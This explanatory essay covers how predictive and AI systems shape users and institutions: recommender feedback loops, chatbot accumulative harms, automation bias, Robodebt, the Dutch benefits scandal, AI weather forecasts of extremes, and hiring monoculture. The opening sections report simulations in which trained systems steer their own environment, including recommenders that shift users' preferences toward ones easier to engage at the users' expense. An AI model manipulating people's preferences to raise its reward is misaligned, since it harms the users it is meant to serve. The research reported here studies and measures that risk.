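In one test, the model had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round. Under ordinary training, the models kept their guesses near zero. Under population-based training with many copies, they often guessed high, which increased their error in that round but reduced it later. The researchers hadn't changed the goal, but copies that happened to make their own later rounds easier performed better,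 so the selection procedure kept them.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left. The researchers stress that they built these shifts into the simulation, so the finding is only that a training method can enlarge them. A proposed remedy rotated the models between copies of the environment so that no model benefited from its own influence. It worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

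*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems with a more direct incentive to steer users' preferences. Some platforms train recommenders with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the long-run results of its actions. If users with certain tastes are easier to keep engaged, moving people towards those tastes increases the system's reward.

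One simulation represented a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers. It measured engagement as the dot product of the two lists, which is high when the item matches the preferences. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. Over ten rounds, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drew users towards those preferences and scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next step.

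Carroll and colleagues then scored the same items by users' original preferences. By this measure, the long-run recommender, which had engaged users most, gave them almost no value (−0.08), while the short-sighted one scored 1.99. When the training also rewarded items that suited users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, engagement fell to 5.28 but the score by original preferences rose to 6.21. The researchers treat random recommendations as a rough stand-in for how preferences would change naturally, which is debatable because these also influence people.

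All these users were simulated. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. One part of the loop did appear among real users in the X experiment. The algorithm changed which accounts they followed, and those accounts shape what the feed shows later. That arguably fits the definition of auto-induced distributional shift, but it doesn't show that the users became easier to predict, or that training favoured the change for that reason. A platform could test whether users become easier to predict by comparing its prediction errors for users it randomly kept on or off the algorithmic feed.

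### From single users to a whole society

Experiments on individual users leave out any effect that reaches everyone at once. Let y be a person's hostility towards the other party. T is 1 if that person uses an algorithmic feed and 0 if not, and S is the share of the population that uses one. A simple model is

y = a + bT + cS

An experiment on a few thousand people can measure how using an algorithmic feed changes a person's own hostility. It barely changes the share of the population using such feeds, so it doesn't measure the effect of widespread use. Moving an entire country onto algorithmic feeds would change average hostility by the sum of the two effects. Widespread use would increase hostility if, for example, politicians adopted an angrier style because it spread well online, and people who never used the feed then heard them on television. Both groups in the experiment would hear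 the same speeches, so comparing them would miss this effect.

If b is zero and c is 5, the experiment finds no effect even though hostility has risen by 5 points across the country. It would find the same if c were zero, or if c were −5 because the feeds spread corrections to malicious rumours. A null result on individuals therefore neither rules out a large social effect nor provides evidence of one.

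Short experiments may also end too soon. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while political identities may need much longer than a few weeks. Studies that take people off social media have found somewhat larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and another in which leaving it during the 2020 election lowered reported net votes for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold set in advance. Leaving a platform removes friends, groups and news along with the ranking. These studies also compare individuals, whereas estimating c would require comparing whole communities, such as regions where an algorithmic feed arrived at different times.

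### Social media as a guide to AI harms

In October 2026, Li, Jiang and Liu used the example of social media to argue, in the position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, that AI safety work pays too little attention to slow harms. They point out that every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow, and they see a similar risk in chatbots. In their example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, breaks no rule and would pass a safety test that checks answers one at a time, but over many conversations the person finds it harder to consider any other view.

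Li and colleagues compare feeds and chatbots step by step. A feed observes clicks and viewing time, while a chatbot receives people's own accounts of their worries. The feed can only choose among existing posts, but the chatbot can write a reply to the user's latest objection and, if it has a memory, carry what it learned into the next conversation. Li and colleagues hypothesize that these differences tighten the loop between observing people and influencing them. They say the comparison shows what to investigate and does not prove that the two technologies have identical effects.

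Direct evidence on chatbots is thin. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. They also cite a four-week study in which researchers assigned people to different types of chatbot use and found no significant effects from the type assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been lonelier to begin with.

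The social media part of the argument is also weaker than it looks. It draws on research into echo chambers and online outrage but omits the Meta experiments, the best-known evidence that large changes in exposure can leave attitudes unchanged. The practical recommendation still holds. Developers who want to claim that months of use are safe should study months of use and define in advance what would count as harm. The paper also builds on the accumulative hypothesis, which claims that many smaller AI harms could weaken society until a trigger causes irreversible collapse. The feed experiments do not test that claim.

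### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to look for such harms before anyone has proved them. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. As Hacker and colleagues set out, these companies must assess four kinds of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
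- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing

Platforms must consider how the design of their recommendation systems contributes to each risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it. These duties depend on a platform's reach, which is one reason Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the EU's AI Act does. They also report complaints that the Digital Services Act never defines "systemic risk", which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. Guidance on civic discourse is especially sparse because member states disagree about how responsible platforms are for political speech. A company could cite an experiment like Meta's as proof that its feed is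 harmless, and the Act doesn't settle whether effects on individual users are enough to assess systemic risk.

The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission did not decide in that case whether X's recommendations cause systemic harm. In January 2026 it widened a separate investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommendation system. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design, including endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations, and had not properly assessed the harm to users' wellbeing. TikTok can contest the case before any final decision.

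The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer users at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling them. Someone who switches will probably see a noticeably different feed. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right about why switching off the algorithm had so little effect on X, people who have used an algorithmic feed for years will still be partly influenced by it through the accounts they follow.

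## How people and institutions come to depend on predictions

Relying on a good predictive tool is usually sensible. Dependence goes further, because people who depend on a tool would do worse without it than they did before they had it. A hospital or benefits office that has used a predictive tool for ten years may find it hard to stop.

Dependence tends to develop in four steps. First, users start to defer to the tool's answers. Then they practise the task less, because the tool does most of it. Eventually they lose the skill, or their employer lets the skilled staff go. Finally, nobody may notice when the tool fails or be able to take over. Experiments support the first step well. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and most of what we know about the last step comes from accidents and scandals.

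### Deferring to the tool

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft while watching several gauges. Some students had a computer aid that pointed out important readings and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

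Professionals also defer to automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

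Many institutions count on a person to catch a predictive tool's mistakes. If the tool errs in a share e of cases and the person catches a share c of those errors, uncaught errors remain in a share e(1 − c) of all cases. With a 5% error rate, that is 1% of cases if the person catches 80% of errors, and 4% if the person catches only 20%. An institution that planned for the higher catch rate but got the lower one would have four times as many uncaught errors as it expected.

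People don't always defer to predictions. Some employment-service caseworkers, for example, ignored their software's recommendations. Incentives probably explain part of why some people defer and others don't. A child-welfare caseworker who overrules a correct warning is in serious trouble, while one who follows a mistaken warning can blame the software.

### Practising less and losing skill

Pilots have worked with automation for longer than people in most professions. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.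 Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying kept these mental skills better.

That study was small, but it suggests that hand-eye skills may survive disuse better than judgement does. This is a concern because predictive tools mostly replace judgement.

Newer evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas, some of which can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, this rate was 59.1% with the software and 46.6% without it. Some studies of everyday practice have found no benefit.

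The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres (Budzyń et al., 2025). In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

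This was an observational study, so the cause could be something other than AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors it changed little, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between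 the first and last phases in either group.

The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors may improve over two years for reasons unrelated to AI. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors worked without it on some patients but still used it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once they stop using the tool. That would reassure a hospital that gives up the software for good, but the Polish study is closer to what happens when software that doctors use every day breaks down.

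Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. If g is the gain when the tool is on, l is the loss when it is off, and q is the share of cases in which it is off, the tool helps on average when

(1 − q)g > ql

If g is the Danish gain of 12.5 points and l is the Polish loss of 6, the tool would have to be unavailable in about two thirds of examinations before it did more harm than good. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies involved different doctors and patients. The average also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. If the same software stops working in every hospital on the same day, no doctor who still has the skill is free to take the extra patients.

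The crash of Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation fails and people have to take over. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the pilots pulled its nose up, stalled it and never recognised the stall. All 228 people on board died. The pilots had to take over suddenly in the conditions they had practised least. A doctor whose predictive software has just failed faces the same problem, although an autopilot mainly controls rather than predicts.

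### Robodebt

Institutions can also lose the ability to check a tool if they remove the people who checked it. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a calculation that did not require AI.

People on Australian benefits report their income every fortnight, and the benefit falls as that fortnight's income rises. Robodebt took the annual income figures that the tax office had from employers, spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what each person had reported. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as income the person had hidden. The averaging was a prediction in the sense that it estimated an unknown fact, fortnightly income, from data.

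Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, stops work, and claims benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the system attributes A$1,000 of income to her in each of those fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, her false debt is 13 × 0.5 × 850, or A$5,525.

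Income averaging works only for people who earn about the same all year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert witness to the later inquiry, points out that many people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

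Officials had used averaging before, but staff normally investigated a mismatch by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt largely dropped this step and left people to prove that they owed nothing. The scheme covered benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so some people needed payslips from years before.

*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to a royal commission.

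The government kept the scheme until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members had repeatedly rejected income averaging by then. Their first-level decisions applied only to the case being decided, and the tribunals didn't publish them, so one person could win without helping others who had the same kind of debt. By not appealing, the government avoided a public ruling that might have ended the scheme.

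Outside oversight also fell short, and the commission criticised both the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with the law.

In 2019 the Federal Court found the method unlawful in a test case, SBS reports. The next year the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. The commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex, but in 2025 the government agreed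 to pay victims a further A$475 million.

A more accurate model would have helped only a little. The government could have asked for the real fortnightly figures instead of estimating them. Its mistake was to treat an estimate as proof and to save money by removing the staff who used to check it.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model trained on past applications to score new ones for the likelihood of errors or fraud. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

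The authority used the model to choose which parents to check, and then applied an extremely harsh rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, or if a form was incomplete, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of their own share could have to repay the full €10,000. The authority labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them ordinary repayment plans. Families lost homes and jobs, and those with low incomes or a migration background were hit hardest.

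Many victims never received a high score from the model. Investigators suspected particular childcare agencies of fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used them, guilty or not. The model therefore explains only part of the scandal, but it had the same flaw as the group investigations, since both used a suspicion about a category of people as evidence against each person in it.

Several levels of review failed. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly and told it to compensate them, but the authority did not. A lawyer inside the authority gave similar advice the same year, and her superiors set it aside. The facts came out only after years of work by journalists, lawyers and two members of parliament.

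A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

### Whether people would decide any better

Wang and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that failures of this kind are hard to avoid in "predictive optimisation". They define this as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Robodebt falls outside this definition because it used no machine learning and dealt only with the past.

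They identify seven flaws and find them across eight real systems, including tools for predicting reoffending, child maltreatment and success in a job. Three of the flaws are familiar from credit scoring: the gap between a good prediction and a good decision, poor proxies, and distribution shift. The other four are:

- Many social outcomes are hard to predict for anyone. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams used thousands of facts about children's lives to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction. The best models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.
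- Accuracy often differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the social causes.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score, which makes the score less informative.
- A fair way to contest decisions costs money and staff, and so reduces the savings that justified the system.

The last point fits Robodebt well. The scheme looked cheap because it shifted the work of checking onto the people it accused.

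Human decisions are often worse than those based on statistical predictions. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared expert judgement with statistical formulas across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated that using an algorithm to decide which defendants in New York City to hold before trial could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

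This is a serious reply, and a general presumption against predictive systems looks too strong in areas where such comparisons exist. But the New York figures come from a simulation that assumes judges would follow the algorithm. There are also alternatives to machine learning besides an official's hunch. A published points rule or a lottery may do nearly as well and be much easier to contest. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a more case-by-case approach. It proposes questions for an agency to work through before building a tool, including whether the tool would predict what the agency cares about.

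Dependence on a model makes it hard to check the claim that people would do worse, though the claim may be true. Neither side discusses this problem much. Kleinberg and colleagues could compare judges with an algorithm only because judges were still deciding, and because some released more defendants than others. An institution that has followed a model for ten years has few recent human decisions to compare it with.

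### Weather that no model has seen

People who cannot work without a tool are most vulnerable when a case is unlike anything in the tool's training data, because the tool is most likely to fail then. Researchers have tested this on weather forecasts.

Traditional forecasts start from an estimate of today's atmosphere and use the equations of physics to calculate what it will do next. AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. They are much faster and often more accurate. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) calls Google DeepMind's model "the one to beat" for hurricanes. But the patterns AI models learn from past weather may not hold at temperatures that nobody has recorded, where the equations of physics still apply.

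*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; 2025 version titled *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*) tests this by comparing the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was any value more extreme than all those measured at that place in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid square and time separately.

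The AI models mostly had smaller errors than the physics-based model HRES across all weather, but HRES did better for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that weather services should keep running both kinds of model.

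Two studies from October 2026 show that comparing these AI models with HRES is less simple than it looked. Developers train most of the AI models to minimise squared error, which makes a model forecast the average of what might happen. Suppose the local record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. The average is 37.8°C, so the AI model doesn't forecast a record even if it has estimated the chances perfectly. HRES calculates a single possible future, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C.

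Looking only at days when a record fell also favours a model that forecasts too many records, because its false alarms don't count. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of mistake for 2022. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the models performed as follows (rounded):

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
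|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Aurora is better than HRES if a missed record does as much harm as a false alarm, but HRES is better if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm, as it probably does in a deadly heatwave. However, Biegert and colleagues also found that most of the models contained about the same amount of information about extremes, so a weather service could catch more records with an AI model by issuing warnings at a lower forecast temperature. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that AI models had more potential accuracy on records than physics-based ones once each model's forecasts were corrected in this way.

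Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing a range of possible futures. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts. Of the heat records in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than all 50. For the AI models, the share hotter than every forecast was 9% to 21%. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics-based forecasts issued 12 hours earlier, while the AI models had given such heat a substantial chance.

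This is good evidence that AI models can forecast ordinary record heat, though it covers only one year and one variable. A simple statistical correction cut the physics-based miss rate to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still did better on fuller measures of accuracy. On some measures, the AI advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the year's weather, but it returned when they checked against 5,778 weather stations. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on what AI models can forecast beyond their training data.

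A storm in Dubai suggests where those limits may be. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours. The most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model forecast over 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

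The successful models had probably learned from similar and stronger storms elsewhere. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers supports this. They trained a model on data without any tropical cyclones of category 3 to 5, and it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed those cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still forecast category 5 storms in that ocean. Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the models could go beyond everything in their training data. An AI model may therefore forecast unprecedented weather in Dubai well if similar weather has occurred elsewhere, but badly if it has not.

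### What retiring the older models would cost

Nobody has yet retired the physics-based models. The US weather agency NOAA put AI models into operation in December 2025, and a spokesperson told CBS News that they are not meant to replace the traditional ones. In April 2026 the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-29* (2026) proposed an upgrade to its physics-based global model. Still, NOAA's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) describes physics-based forecasting as "at a crossroads", and a weather service short of money may question paying for a slow model that is usually less accurate than the AI models.

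Most AI weather models still depend on physics-based forecasting systems. They start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which agencies make by combining observations with a physics-based model. According to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA also used such estimates to fine-tune its version of GraphCast. Closing the whole physics-based system would remove both the starting point and the source of new training data. A few newer models forecast directly from observations, so this dependence may weaken.

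The second reason is that the two approaches make different mistakes. InsideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that in early tests, combining AI and physics-based forecasts consistently beat using either alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to get the same records wrong, so a second AI model would be a weaker backup.

Suppose a weather service retires its physics-based model and, years later, its AI models miss a storm unlike any on record. Forecasters would have had no physics-based forecast to make them doubt the AI models. Rebuilding the old system would mean finding people who understand millions of lines of unmaintained code. Until then, retiring it would have looked like a sensible way to save money, because ordinary years would not have shown the need for a backup.

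### Whether a person in charge can prevent this

Governments' usual remedy is to require a person to oversee the system. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safe while shifting the blame to the person overseeing it. The Dutch officials who saw a score without the reasons for it are a fair example.

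Adding a person to an AI system may even reduce accuracy. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, probably because they could tell when to trust it.

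Oversight can work under better conditions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about each family and the authority to disagree with the scores, and they were less likely to follow the wrong ones. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

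The EU's AI Act tries to create some of these conditions. Developers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and public benefits, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

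These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but institutions also have another year or more to build their work around systems that people may be unable to oversee. The Act doesn't require an institution to show that its overseers catch errors, or that its staff could do the work without the system.

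Both can be tested. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could similarly plant known errors among its cases to measure what share its staff catch. To help pilots maintain their skills, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to have them fly by hand when conditions allow. A hospital could likewise schedule some colonoscopies without AI, but if the software works as well as it did in Denmark, doctors would miss some adenomas they would have found with it.

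## What happens when many decision-makers share one model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. A second AI weather model is a poor backup if it misses the same storms as the first, and employers, banks and public bodies run a similar risk when they buy their predictions from the same supplier.

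Hiring is the best-studied case. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same vendor, HireVue. Critics say that sharing a model makes decisions worse overall and leads decision-makers to reject the same people everywhere. The support for the first claim is mostly mathematical. One large study supports the second, but there is also a strong argument against it.

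### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose n analysts estimate the same number, such as next year's default rate. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and any two analysts' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

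Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If 100 analysts make independent errors, each with variance σ², the error of their average has a variance of 0.01σ². If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, the variance is about 0.31σ², so their average is only about as accurate as that of three independent analysts. Adding more analysts cannot bring the variance below 0.3σ². If they all use the same model, ρ is 1 and their average is no more accurate than one analyst's estimate.

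A job or loan applicant needs only one acceptance, so correlated errors harm applicants by making it more likely that everyone refuses the same person. If ten lenders each wrongly refuse a creditworthy borrower 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten refuse the same borrower about once in 10 million cases. If they share a model, all ten refuse that borrower 20% of the time.

Even without a shared model, decision-makers' errors would not be fully independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that human recruiters make correlated errors. They tend, for example, to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents. Separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data, so their errors are correlated too.

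### Better for each firm, worse for both

A shared model can make hiring worse even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

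An invented example shows how the result comes about. The candidates are Ana, who is excellent, and two ordinary ones who are equally good. Each firm's staff rank Ana first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. Ana gets a job unless the algorithm ranks her last, so her chance is 80%.

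If both firms use their own staff, the first firm hires Ana 50% of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the ordinary candidates, and the second firm's staff rank the candidates independently. They hire Ana if they ranked her first (50%), or if they ranked her second and the first firm has just hired the person above her (half of 25%). That comes to 62.5%, so Ana's overall chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81.25%. The less accurate rankings give a better combined result because the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake.

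Even so, neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. This table shows a firm's own chance of hiring Ana, averaged over the two possible hiring orders:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | **47.5%** | **40.0%** |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of 40.6%.

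Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if two conditions hold, then for staff of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap. The first condition is that when two independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice is better, on average, than its second. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

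This danger differs from the vulnerability to sudden shocks that the farming comparison suggests. A shared credit model might work well for years until a recession changes who defaults, and then every lender misjudges the same borrowers at once. Trading firms with similar models may all try to sell on the same day. In Ana's case there is no shock. The algorithm remains as accurate as its maker promised, but the firms lose a little in every round of hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that such a loss may be hard to notice because no crisis draws attention to it.

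The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the people hired were worth about 4% less than if both firms had relied on their own staff to rank candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, the problem disappears. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The theorem shows that the trap is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is among real employers.

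*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) has since established a limit on the loss for any number of firms. If the firms choose their sources of advice freely and reach a point where none would gain by switching, the people they hire are worth, in total, at least half as much as under the best possible combination of choices. In Ana's case, the best combination is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own staff, which gives her an 85% chance of a job. The firms' own choices give her an 80% chance, which is about 6% lower.

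The proof compares the people hired under the best combination with those hired under the firms' actual choices. Under the actual choices, some of the people in the best combination would already have gone to an earlier firm. If they account for at least half of the best combination's total value, the actual outcome includes them, so it is worth at least half as much as the best one. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who would still have been available. Each firm could then have switched to the source it uses in the best combination and done at least as well, on average, as by hiring those people. No firm would gain by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

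The three researchers find this reassuring, but a guarantee of half still permits a large loss. The guarantee also requires any ranking to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Systematic bias can break that condition, and the guarantee weakens as the bias grows. The researchers' model also assumes that no worker costs an employer more than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for such workers, and in that case sharing an algorithm can turn a gain into a loss. The guarantee covers only the total value employers get from their hires, so it doesn't protect any particular applicant.

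### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers, to find out whether the same applicants get turned down everywhere they apply. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

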